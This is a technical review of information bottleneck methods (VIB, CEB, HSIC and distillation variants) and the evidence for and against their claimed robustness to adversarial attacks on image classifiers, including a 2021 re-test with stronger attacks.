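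In the memorization test, Fischer replaced the training labels with fixed random ones. The deterministic networks always began to memorize them after about 40 epochs (passes through the training data), while no VIB or CEB network with ρ below 6 learned anything in 100 epochs. Fischer considers this dataset information-free. That is true for new images, but each training image still has one fixed label, so a code holding only the memorized label would minimize the objective. The networks didn't find that solution, which shows that noise and the penalty slow learning but doesn't show that the objective rules out memorization.

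Fischer also trained 62-layer CIFAR-10 networks using a variant of CEB that learns codes for images and labels together. He trained three at ρ = 0 and three at ρ = 5 and kept the most accurate of each. The ρ = 0 network reached 97.51% on the standard test set and 93.6% on a newly collected one, while the ρ = 5 network reached 97.06% and 91.9%. The larger gap between the networks on the new images is some evidence that compression helps with a mild natural shift, but it comes from only two selected networks.

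### Twenty-five networks on CIFAR-10

Fischer and Alemi varied ρ more finely, from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. At each value they trained one CEB network, a wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. They also trained one deterministic network for comparison. Training lasted 1,500 epochs and used AutoAugment, a set of automatically selected image changes such as rotations and colour shifts. It included no attacked images.

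Of the 25 networks, the eight with ρ below 1 collapsed to chance accuracy. Fischer and Alemi attribute this to a lack of capacity, since they could train at lower ρ only by making networks larger. The other 17 had accuracy close to the deterministic network's on clean images. The attacks were 20-step PGD, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit chosen so that the two attacks would be about equally difficult for a network of the same size that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained.

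| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L2 attack | Accuracy under L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEB, ρ from 1 to 5 | 93.9–95.1% | Over 80% for the stronger models | Above 8%; many beat the adversarially trained network |
| Deterministic | 94.4% | 66% | 8% |
| Deterministic, with batch normalization | 97.3% | 73% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | 45.7% | About as low as under L2, by design |

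Among the CEB networks, robustness rose as ρ fell. These networks all trained with the same noise, so the trend is evidence that the penalty affects measured robustness. The gap between CEB and the deterministic network is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of the noise and the penalty. At ρ = 5, where the penalty is weakest, the deterministic network did better than CEB under some of the larger L2 attacks.

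Fischer and Alemi removed batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using statistics from the current training batch, because small CIFAR-10 networks that used it were much less robust to L∞ attacks. With it, CEB networks of this size rarely kept more than 10% accuracy under these attacks, although lower ρ still helped. CEB's robustness to L∞ attacks therefore depended on an architectural change that has nothing to do with information. Removing batch normalization also reduced accuracy. Fischer and Alemi say the networks became robust without losing accuracy relative to the deterministic baseline, which is true of the baseline without batch normalization. However, the CEB networks were between 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the 97.3% network.

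Under the L2 attack, the deterministic network, which had no defence, beat the adversarially trained one by 20 points. Fischer and Alemi interpret this as evidence that adversarial training failed to generalize to an attack not used in training. It could also mean that 20 steps of PGD failed to find harmful inputs for the other networks. Researchers tested this possibility with stronger attacks in 2021.

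Fischer addressed a similar worry about his 62-layer network at ρ = 0. He generated adversarial images using the ρ = 5 network and the adversarially trained one, and found that these lowered the ρ = 0 network's accuracy less than direct attacks did. He concluded that its gradients were not misleading the attacks. This is weak evidence, because images that fool one network may not fool another, so the direct attacks could still have missed worse inputs.

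Fischer and Alemi also report corruption scores for two CIFAR-10 models. The score is the error under noise, blur and similar damage relative to a baseline network, so lower is better. It was 61.2 for a model with ρ = 5 and 52.0 for one with ρ = 0, a reduction of 15%. The ρ = 0 network among the 25 had collapsed, so the 52.0 score must belong to another model. The scores probably come from Fischer's two 62-layer networks, which used exactly these two settings, though neither paper confirms this. If so, the two models had a different objective and a much deeper architecture than the others in the experiment. Fischer and Alemi acknowledge that the scores are unsuitable for comparison with other work, because AutoAugment's changes in brightness and contrast match two of the corruptions.

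### Eighty-six networks on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi trained ResNets with 50 and 152 layers, each without AutoAugment, with it, and with it at double width. For each of these six configurations, they trained one ordinary cross-entropy network and ten CEB networks with ρ from 1 to 10. They also trained 20 networks with the consistent classifier, for a total of 86. All other training settings were the same.

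The table gives error rates in percent, with the ordinary network first and the selected CEB network second. The ImageNet-C column is the average error over 15 corruptions at five strengths. The figures come from the version published in September 2020. Fischer and Alemi's February preprint had different attack settings and results.

| Network | ρ | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ |
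|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no AutoAugment | 4 | 24.0 → 22.8 | 60.9 → 56.9 | 96.8 → 94.9 | 99.7 → 80.2 | 99.5 → 91.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 22.5 → 21.9 | 50.8 → 49.0 | 94.2 → 92.0 | 99.7 → 89.7 | 99.4 → 97.3 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 3 | 21.8 → 20.2 | 48.9 → 45.5 | 89.8 → 88.1 | 99.8 → 84.5 | 99.4 → 93.2 |
| ResNet-152, no AutoAugment | 3 | 22.4 → 21.6 | 56.8 → 51.9 | 93.4 → 91.5 | 99.4 → 70.9 | 99.4 → 83.8 |
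| ResNet-152 | 3 | 20.7 → 19.9 | 45.2 → 43.3 | 87.1 → 86.5 | 99.2 → 69.1 | 99.4 → 83.8 |
| ResNet-152, double width | 2 | 20.7 → 19.3 | 45.5 → 41.8 | 84.6 → 82.0 | 99.1 → 68.0 | 99.3 → 79.3 |

CEB had the lower error in every pair. Clean error fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points and ImageNet-C error by 1.8 to 4.9, so better clean accuracy does not fully explain the gain under corruption. CEB also had lower error in 89 of the 90 comparisons on individual corruptions. The exception was contrast on the ResNet-152 with AutoAugment, where its error was 0.1 points higher. Gains were larger on the three kinds of pixel noise, at 5.2 points on average, than on the four kinds of blur, at 2.5. This would make sense if training with a noisy code mainly makes a network more tolerant of noise, although CEB adds its noise near the output and not to the pixels.

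The gains on the unedited photographs of ImageNet-A were modest, ranging from 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. A gain of 0.6 points is 45 of the set's 7,500 images, which could easily be chance. The best of these CEB networks still misclassified 82% of the set.

Both attacks used ten steps of PGD towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The L∞ limit was 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and Fischer and Alemi chose the L2 limit so that both attacks lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy about equally. For the ResNet-50 without AutoAugment, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 19.8% under the L2 attack and from 0.5% to 9.0% under the L∞ attack. Fischer and Alemi call the L2 gain a 66-fold increase, but the ratio is large mostly because the starting accuracy was so low.

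Fischer and Alemi conclude that AutoAugment reduced robustness to these attacks, because the ResNet-50 trained with it kept only 10.3% accuracy under the L2 attack. But that network's CEB penalty was also about seven times weaker than that of the CEB network trained without AutoAugment, since the selected ρ was 6 rather than 4. The weaker penalty can't fully explain the low accuracy, because the double-width network trained with AutoAugment had a stronger penalty, at ρ = 3, and still kept only 15.5%.

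### Choosing ρ, and training each network once

Fischer and Alemi selected the ρ with the best clean accuracy, measured on the same images used for the clean errors in the table. CEB thus had ten chances to do well on those images, compared with one for the ordinary network. If ten equally good networks varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best would score about 0.3 points better than a typical one. That would account for half of the smallest clean gain but only a fifth of the largest. This affects the robustness results less, because they were not used to select ρ, except that ties were settled in favour of the lower value. Selecting for robustness would probably have led to even lower values.

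The only tie was for the ResNet-152 with AutoAugment, where five networks with ρ between 3 and 8 had clean accuracies within 0.1 points of one another, although the weight on the penalty varies by a factor of about 150 across that range. Clean accuracy here hardly depended on the strength of the penalty, so some of the gain over the ordinary network may come from the noise. An experiment with the same noise and no penalty would have tested this directly, but the closest one used ρ = 10, where the weight is about 0.00005.

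Each ImageNet result also comes from a single training run, so the variation in error between runs is unknown. Small differences therefore deserve little trust, such as the 0.2 points of clean accuracy by which the consistent classifier beat standard CEB at double width. CEB did better on every summary measure in all six pairs, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The results from these networks also only partly support Fischer's hypothesis. No ResNet-50 trained successfully at ρ = 0, the setting meant to produce the minimum necessary information. A ResNet-152 did, but only with a lower learning rate and without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. It reached about 72% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the ordinary ResNet-152 with AutoAugment. The best values of ρ tended to be lower for larger networks, and Fischer and Alemi expect them to approach 0 as capacity grows.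 At the sizes they trained, moderate compression gave the best clean accuracy.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure expected calibration error, Fischer and Alemi sorted predictions into 30 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If every prediction had 80% confidence and 70% were correct, the error would be 0.10.

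A more accurate network can score better on this measure without estimating its own uncertainty any better. To reduce that effect, they selected the CEB network whose accuracy was closest to the ordinary network's in each setting. In four of the six settings, this network had a lower ρ than the one used before. CEB had the lower average calibration error in all six, on clean images and at all five strengths of corruption, and its error was still lower when they used the most accurate CEB networks instead.

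Fischer had found a narrower range of useful ρ values on Fashion-MNIST. All the networks he examined became more overconfident during training. Those with ρ = 0 ended only slightly overconfident, but at ρ = 2 VIB and CEB were already almost as overconfident as the deterministic network. On ImageNet, the benefit persisted at ρ = 2 and above. The ImageNet comparison did not include methods that correct a network's confidence after training, so it does not show whether an ordinary network with such a correction would do as well.

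## The 2021 re-test with stronger attacks

In 2021, Korshunova and colleagues published a short workshop paper that cast doubt on the robustness results in both the 2016 VIB paper and the 2020 paper on CEB and robustness. One of them, Alexander Alemi, was an author of both earlier papers, and the other four were then working at DeepMind. They trained new VIB and CEB classifiers and attacked them with stronger methods. They concluded that information bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence, and that gradient obfuscation had probably inflated the earlier scores.

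### How an attack can miss errors that exist

PGD relies on the model's gradients, so a model can look robust simply because its gradients lead the attack away from inputs the model gets wrong.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and adapted attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Some of the seven contained a step with no usable derivative. Some drew random numbers at test time, which made each gradient a noisy estimate. Others ran the image through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

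Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design makes the problem unavoidable. When a network instead learns weights that mislead gradient attacks, they call it gradient masking. Korshunova and colleagues use "gradient obfuscation" for both, but what they suspected is closer to masking, because the only part of a bottleneck that necessarily hides the gradient is its noise, which an attacker can average away.

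Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a long list of checks for faulty attacks. These are the most relevant to bottleneck models:

- Restart the attack from many random points. If one run succeeds on an image 20% of the time, ten independent runs succeed at least once 89% of the time.
- Vary the loss that the attack maximizes. Suppose the correct class leads the only serious rival by 20 points of score. The cross-entropy is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and halving the lead raises it only to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Rounding can erase differences this small, while a loss that measures the lead directly changes by 10.
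- Average the gradient over many draws of the model's noise, and also attack with the noise held fixed. An attack that fails even with fixed noise is probably faulty.
- Allow changes large enough to erase the image. With an L∞ limit of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image mid-grey. The classifier then receives the same input each time and can do no better than guess.

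Carlini and colleagues add that an attack with no size limit should always succeed, and they warn against default settings, because researchers tuned those on other models. The soccer-ball attack of 2016 used default settings, and it sometimes failed even though it had no size limit.

### MNIST: above chance on images that could be grey

Korshunova and colleagues based their MNIST models on the original VIB code and trained ten at each β with different random seeds. Clean accuracy ranged from 98.2% to 98.9% across the models. VIB did much better than the deterministic baseline under the one-step gradient attack, reproducing that part of the 2016 result, but the best β was 0.01 rather than the 0.1 found in the earlier work.

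The first warning sign came at ε = 0.5, where some VIB models stayed above 10% accuracy. An attacker can turn every image the same grey at this ε, so a classifier can do no better than always guess the most common digit, which is right for about 11% of the MNIST test set. Any higher accuracy means the attack missed some errors.

A one-step attack can easily fail to produce the grey image, because it moves every pixel by the full 0.5 and a digit made only of black and white pixels turns grey only if the gradient has the right sign at all 784. But the attack can succeed without producing that image, and the same single step had cut the deterministic network of 2016 to about 1% accuracy. The gradients of the VIB models were evidently less useful for finding harmful inputs.

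The researchers then ran PGD at ε = 0.2 on the models with β = 0.01, using 40 steps of size 0.01. Those steps add up to 0.4, enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range. Accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added restarts. At ε = 0.1, with restarts, the VIB models could be less robust than the deterministic baseline, which had neither noise nor a penalty.

This overturns the impression left by the one-step attack and explains why a single PGD run would have been misleading. When a model has useful gradients, PGD finds any nearby error from most starting points, so extra restarts change the score only a little.

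### CIFAR-10: 15.8% at best

For CIFAR-10, the encoder was an 18-layer residual network followed by the same small network used for MNIST. Korshunova and colleagues trained each setting with ten random seeds for 1,000 epochs. They excluded runs that collapsed to chance accuracy, which happened mostly at the strongest compression. The remaining models had clean accuracy above 90%.

The re-test began with a standard attack of 20 PGD steps from one random start. Some deterministic models, trained with no defence, scored higher than the 45.8% that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained network. These models had no information penalty and no noise, so compression could not explain their high scores. The scores resemble the 2020 result in which an undefended CIFAR-10 network beat an adversarially trained one under L2 attacks, and they make a faulty attack a more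 likely explanation for that result too.

More restarts again cut the scores of the CEB models sharply. Korshunova and colleagues then ran a much heavier sequence of attacks:

| Attack | Loss it works on | Restarts | Steps per restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD, for comparison | Cross-entropy | 1 | 20 |
| AutoPGD | Cross-entropy | 5 | 100 |
| AutoPGD | Difference of logits ratio | 5 | 100 |
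| MultiTargeted | Margin between class scores | 10 | 200 |

AutoPGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The difference of logits ratio is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot weaken the attack just by becoming more confident. MultiTargeted pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. An image still classified correctly after the whole sequence had been through at least 3,000 gradient steps, 150 times as many as in the standard run.

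Every deterministic model fell to 0% accuracy. The best CEB model, with ρ = 2, kept 15.8%, and results for the same setting varied widely between seeds. Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% for Madry's adversarial training at nearly the same L∞ limit. Their attacks were different, but a gap of 31 points largely undermines the claim that CEB outperforms adversarial training against L∞ attacks.

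The comparison with the undefended network is harder to judge because the 15.8% score, though clearly better than zero, comes from the best of ten seeds at one of several settings. Some other seeds produced much weaker models with the same objective. Korshunova and colleagues suspect that poor initialization and the difficulty of training bottleneck models are to blame, but the attacks may also have succeeded unevenly because the gradients were unreliable.

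To see why gradients were unreliable, they plotted the loss of the 15.8% model around individual test images. Each plot shows two directions from the original image, one towards the worst input PGD had found and one chosen at random. The surfaces were very flat over much of the allowed region, unlike the smooth slopes typical of adversarially trained networks.

On a flat loss surface, the gradient gives an attack almost no information about which way to move. Each PGD step has the same size however small the gradient is, so the attack keeps moving, but its direction depends on tiny local variations. The researchers also describe the loss surfaces of bottleneck models as highly non-smooth, which is compatible with flatness if a plateau ends in a sudden rise. An attack that happens to start near the edge of the plateau reaches the rise, which would explain why restarts helped so much. From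 the plots, the researchers also inferred that CEB may be robust to changes much smaller than 8/255.

### Where the re-test stops short

Korshunova and colleagues used a considerably smaller CIFAR-10 network than the 2020 CEB study and trained it with only random crops and flips instead of AutoAugment. Fischer and Alemi had found that larger networks could tolerate stronger compression, so a large CEB network might have kept more than 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues did not attack the original models or run ImageNet experiments.

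All of their attacks used L∞ limits, so they did not test CEB's high scores under L2 attacks. Those scores came from the same kind of 20-step PGD run, which is good reason to doubt them, but we don't know how CEB would score under a better L2 attack.

The CIFAR-10 sequence also used only gradient attacks. The full AutoAttack includes a random search that needs no gradients, and Carlini and colleagues recommend such searches for models suspected of gradient masking. The true robustness of the 15.8% model may therefore be even lower.

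Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments "inconclusive" on whether bottleneck models are more robust than undefended deterministic ones. They have much stronger evidence that the earlier attacks were too weak to support the earlier claims. They recommend that future work on bottleneck robustness include basic checks for gradient obfuscation, especially when comparing bottlenecks with adversarial training.

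### An average cannot bound the worst case

Even without these experiments, there is a reason to doubt that an information penalty protects against attack. The compression term can be written as

I(X;Z) = average over inputs x of KL[ p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ]

and each input counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose one input in a million has a code with a divergence of 100 nats, enormous by the standards of a ten-class code. It raises the average by only 0.0001 nats. An adversarial image is far rarer than one in a million, because natural photographs almost never contain the exact pattern of pixel changes that an attacker computes. The encoder can do almost anything with such an image without affecting the mutual information.

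The loss covers only the training images, so an attacker's image has zero weight during training. Increasing β does not help, because it multiplies a quantity that excludes the attacker's images. The prediction term rewards correct answers only on the training images, so it does not penalize errors on images a short distance away.

Carlini and colleagues give a standard definition of adversarial loss that makes the contrast clear:

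average over images x of [ maximum loss over all x′ within ε of x ]

This is also an average, but it averages the maximum for each image, so one harmful point near an image is enough to count against the model. Random testing rarely finds such points. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

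In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the gap in a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has a stochastic encoder and the same kind of compression penalty as VIB, but its decoder reconstructs the input instead of predicting a label. They built one with so few possible inputs and codes that the entire encoder fit in a table with one row per input. The decoder became smooth during training, but the encoder did not, because the training objective weights each row by how often that input occurs in the data. Inputs that never occurred had zero weight, so their rows kept their random initial values, and neighbouring inputs could end up with unrelated codes.

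A deep network is less extreme than a table because all inputs share the same weights, and training on one image also changes the codes of similar ones. This may well produce some smoothness near the training data, but that smoothness is a side effect of the architecture and training procedure, and neither VIB nor CEB requires it. As Korshunova and colleagues point out, a bottleneck model can have its decision boundaries anywhere between the training images.

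### A toy problem where one bit is enough

Perhaps compression still helps indirectly, by making the network ignore fragile features. Korshunova and colleagues tested this with a two-feature problem in which the right thing to ignore is obvious. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features depend on it as follows:

- x₁ is uniform between 0 and 10 when y = +1, and between −10 and 0 when y = −1.
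- x₂ has the same sign as y 90% of the time and the opposite sign otherwise, with a size uniform between 0 and 1.

The sign of x₁ always gives the label, so an ideal code needs just one bit and can drop x₂. The sign of x₂ alone provides only 0.53 bits about the label, and it adds nothing once x₁ is known. x₁ is also much harder to attack, because a change of 1 can reverse its sign for only 10% of the points but can reverse the sign of x₂ for all of them.

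The trained VIB classifier nevertheless used both features, and an attack that shifted x₂ by 1 against the label lowered its accuracy. To see how much even a minor dependence can matter, consider a linear rule that predicts the sign of x₁ + 5x₂. On clean data, it errs only when x₂ has the wrong sign and x₁ is too small to outweigh it, which gives 97.5% accuracy. After the attack on x₂, accuracy falls to 70%. A rule that used x₁ alone would stay at 100%. (In their appendix, Korshunova and colleagues describe the attacked points differently, as samples drawn only from the low-density regions of the data.)

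Because x₂ is redundant, this failure cannot be due to the label requiring a fragile feature. Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training algorithm, the approximate objective, and the conflict between the objective's two terms. Noise in the code may also contribute. When x₁ is close to zero, a smooth encoder gives the two classes similar codes, and noise makes them hard to tell apart. This makes x₂ useful, even though it would be unnecessary if the encoder computed the exact sign of x₁.

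A second toy problem, taken from work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, had one robust feature that matched the label 95% of the time and 100 fragile Gaussian features with mean 0.3y and variance 1. VIB was more robust than a linear deterministic classifier here, though oddly only when it sampled its codes at test time, and it lost accuracy on clean inputs. Compression need not favour the single robust feature, because the sum of the fragile features is also a single number, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An exact information bottleneck should therefore keep that sum, even though an attacker can reverse it by shifting each feature by 0.6. Such a shift may also change the correct label, as the researchers acknowledge, so this problem is weaker evidence than the first.

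### The parallel dispute over β-VAE

A similar disagreement arose over β-VAE, a VAE that multiplies the compression penalty by β. An attacker tries to change an image slightly in a way that greatly changes its reconstruction, such as turning a shoe into a shirt.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, argue that a larger β makes such attacks harder. They call a model r-robust to a change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to lie within distance r of the original one. For small changes, they derive a lower bound on the L2 change that a model can withstand:

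margin ≥ σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of the encoder's noise, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the code means with respect to the pixels. p is the probability that noise alone leaves the reconstruction within r, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and ‖J‖ = 2, the margin is 0.5 × 1.28 / 2 = 0.32. Doubling the noise and halving the derivatives would raise the margin to 1.28 if p stayed the same. But more noise tends to lower p, and the margin falls to zero at p = 0.5.

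In Camuto and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a larger β increased the noise and reduced the derivatives. The margins grew as the formula predicts, and the models withstood attacks better. Too large a β ruined the reconstructions even without an attack. These results suggest that compression may help by adding noise and making the encoder less sensitive, though the bound depends on those two quantities and not directly on the number of bits. Adding a constant to σ, without increasing β, also raised the noise and increased the margins.

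Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, reached a less favourable conclusion on Fashion-MNIST. For 500 pairs of images, they searched for small changes to one image that would give it the code of the other. As β rose, the attacked images remained close to the originals, but their reconstructions still resembled the attacker's target more than the original image. The attacked codes also moved less far from the original ones, which would suggest robustness if considered alone.

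Compression may directly shorten the distance between codes. In their models, the average compression penalty fell from 15.1 nats at β = 1 to 3.9 nats at β = 10, so the codes of all images lay closer to the shared reference and probably to one another. An attacker then needs to move a code less far to reach a different image's code. Measuring robustness by that distance therefore favours models with a large β, even if the attacks succeed just as often.

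The two studies used different data, attacks and measures, and their findings can both be true. Camuto and colleagues' evidence is about relative improvement, while Kuzina and colleagues' is about whether the resulting models are safe. A larger β may increase the change needed for a successful attack but still leave that change well within an attacker's reach.

If Cemgil and colleagues' diagnosis is right, tuning β cannot solve the problem, because the objective still ignores inputs outside the training data. They therefore generate such inputs during training. For each image, they use PGD to search for a nearby image with a very different code, and an added loss term pulls the two codes together. They report large gains in the adversarial accuracy of downstream classifiers on MNIST, a coloured version of MNIST and CelebA celebrity faces. Members of the same group also report greater robustness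 in a follow-up, *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), after training the encoder to give consistent codes to images that its own decoder generates.

Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues dropped the stochastic code and proposed a deterministic autoencoder that they describe as more robust. The methods from Cemgil's group keep the compression penalty, but their reported gains come from constraining the encoder on additional inputs. The smooth-encoder method uses attacked images for this, which makes it close to adversarial training without labels.

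## Information constraints added to adversarial training

Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images, which an information penalty alone does not do. Each step searches for a harmful change to every image in the batch, usually with PGD, and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. Researchers can combine the two methods by adding an information bottleneck to this procedure, in the hope that the network will drop fragile detail that adversarial training leaves in place.

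A good test would compare the same adversarially trained network with and without the constraint, under AutoAttack or a stronger attack. Few experiments do this. Most compare a new method with older ones that differ from it in several ways, so the choice of baseline matters as much as the score when judging the constraint's effect.

### A kernel measure of dependence at every layer

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, replace mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether similar inputs tend to have similar codes. A function called a kernel gives each pair of inputs a similarity, and another kernel does the same for their codes. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. For a batch of n images, the estimate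 is

HSIC(X,Z) ≈ trace(K_X · H · K_Z · H) / (n−1)²

K_X and K_Z are the tables of similarities between inputs and between codes, and H subtracts the averages. For a batch of two images, the estimate reduces to (1−a)(1−b), where a is the similarity of the images and b that of their codes. If both are 0.2, the estimate is 0.64. If the network makes the codes more similar, so that b rises to 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.08.

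The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) changes smoothly with the distances between codes, so it works on a deterministic network without added noise. But it does not measure information in bits. If the kernel's width is fixed, scaling up every code changes HSIC but leaves mutual information the same.

Wang and colleagues add two sums over all layers j to the usual loss:

loss + λx · Σ HSIC(X,Zj) − λy · Σ HSIC(Y,Zj)

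In the two-image example, one layer adds (1−b) · [λx(1−a) − λy(1−c)] to the loss, where c is the similarity of the labels. Two images of the same class have c = 1, so the loss falls as their codes merge. If the images come from different classes with c = 0, the loss falls as their codes separate, provided λy exceeds λx(1−a).

To combine this with adversarial training, the program computes the usual loss on attacked images and the two HSIC sums on the original ones, so the constraint still does not apply to the attacked images.

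Wang and colleagues also offer theoretical support. For a classifier with a single output, they prove that HSIC(X,Z) is at least a constant times the variance of that output. Reducing HSIC to zero would thus force the same output for every image, which is why they need the label term. But a classifier that outputs +1 for half the images and −1 for the other half has a variance of 1 whether or not it is robust. The theorem therefore limits how far HSIC can fall in an accurate network, but it is little evidence that lowering HSIC makes the network more robust to attacks.

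Their other theorem bounds the average change in the output when an attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the input. It assumes Gaussian inputs, and the bound grows with the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. More importantly, the theorem uses the same δ for every image it averages over. A real attacker computes a different perturbation for each image, which can do far more damage than any single perturbation applied to all of them.

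### Penalizing sensitivity instead of total information

Mutual information ignores the size of the pixel change that an attacker needs. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, add a penalty that depends on it directly, the Fisher information of the code with respect to the input:

Φ(Z|X) = average of ‖∇x log p(z|x)‖²

The gradient ∇x describes how the probability of a code changes as the input changes. If an image moves by a small distance ε, the KL divergence between its old and new code distributions is at most about ½ε² times the Fisher information at that image. (Pensia and colleagues write this as an equality in every direction, but with several input dimensions it is an upper bound.)

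A single feature X with variance v shows the difference between the two penalties. Let the code be Z = aX + N, where the noise N has variance 1. Then

I(X;Z) = ½·log2(1 + a²v) and Φ(Z|X) = a²

Suppose a faint feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a bold one has a standard deviation of 10. To carry 1 bit about either, the encoder needs a²v = 3, so a² is 300 for the faint feature and 0.03 for the bold one. The information penalty is the same for both, but the Fisher penalty is 10,000 times larger for the faint feature. An attacker who shifts the faint feature by 0.1 moves its code by 1.7 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 0.017 for the same shift in the bold feature. The Fisher penalty therefore discourages the encoder from amplifying faint features, which an ordinary bottleneck allows.

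Pensia and colleagues prove that a limit on Fisher information also limits mutual information. The converse does not hold, because a feature can become ever fainter while the encoder raises *a* to keep the mutual information at 1 bit.

They illustrate the effect with a two-feature classifier. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the features have variances of 2 and 0.2. The best linear classifier on clean data relies almost entirely on the less variable feature and is 99% accurate. If an attacker can move each point by an L2 distance of 1, its accuracy drops to 58%. A classifier that weights both features equally is 91% accurate on clean data and 65% accurate under the same attack. As the Fisher penalty increases, the chosen weights become more equal.

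However, this penalty uses the gradient only at the data points, so, like the information penalty, it allows abrupt changes a short distance away. Pensia and colleagues derive a guarantee for whole regions around the inputs, but they assume that the code distribution has bounded third derivatives, which rules out arbitrarily abrupt changes. They describe the goal as identical to that of adversarial training. This overstates the similarity, because adversarial training searches the permitted region for errors instead of extrapolating from its centre.

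Their MNIST experiment does not test the combination with adversarial training either, and it includes no adversarially trained network for comparison. It uses only the one-step gradient attack, with ten random starts and a perturbation limit of 0.1. For a one-layer network, accuracy under attack was 14.3% without the penalty and rose as the penalty's weight increased, while clean accuracy fell.

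### A robust teacher decides what to keep

Huafeng Kuang and colleagues introduced information bottleneck distillation in 2023. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Here the teacher is itself adversarially trained. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, reproduced the method and set out its loss, which has three parts:

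- On original images, the student learns to match the teacher's predicted probabilities, with a weight of 0.1.
- On images attacked with PGD, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities with a weight of 0.9.
- On the attacked images, a further term penalizes squared differences between the internal features of student and teacher, with a weight of 0.8. A learned table of attention weights determines how strongly to match each pair of layers.

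Kuang and colleagues treat matching the teacher's probabilities as the prediction term of a bottleneck and matching its features as the compression term. Feature matching is only loosely a compression term, because VIB and CEB compare codes with a reference shared by many images, whereas the teacher's features provide a different reference for each image. A student that copied those features exactly would have zero penalty, however much they reveal about the input. At most, the term discourages the student from keeping information that the teacher has dropped, so the amount of compression depends on the teacher.

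### Adding a second teacher

Robust teachers usually lose some accuracy on clean images and pass this weakness on to their students. Takahashi and colleagues therefore add a "clean teacher", trained only on clean images. In double distillation, the clean teacher supplies the target probabilities for clean images, and the robust teacher supplies everything else. In joint distillation, the student also matches the clean teacher's internal features.

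For CIFAR-10, the student was an 18-layer residual network with about 11 million parameters, and each teacher had 46 million. Training used PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 10 or 20 steps. The models were tested against the one-step gradient attack, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in percent for the main methods compared. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on original and attacked images. RSLAD trains a student on a robust teacher's probabilities without matching internal features, and InfoAT is another attempt to build the bottleneck principle into adversarial training.

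| Method | Teacher | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | None | 83.40 | 47.76 | 56.21 | 25.48 |
| TRADES | None | 83.51 | 49.75 | 57.37 | 24.94 |
| HSIC bottleneck | None | 85.07 | 49.75 | 59.09 | 25.25 |
| InfoAT | None | 83.99 | 49.78 | 59.13 | 25.52 |
| RSLAD | Robust | 83.40 | 51.49 | 58.05 | 28.39 |
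| Information bottleneck distillation | Robust | 83.62 | 51.78 | 58.28 | 29.04 |
| Double distillation | Robust and clean | 84.08 | 51.69 | 59.09 | 28.26 |
| Joint distillation | Robust and clean | 84.02 | 51.89 | 59.45 | 28.79 |

In the 2021 re-test, CEB's scores fell sharply as the attacks got stronger. Information bottleneck distillation falls only from 54.69% under PGD to 51.78% under AutoAttack, a slightly smaller drop than TRADES has. Gradient obfuscation is therefore not an obvious concern here, but it is harder to determine where the gains come from.

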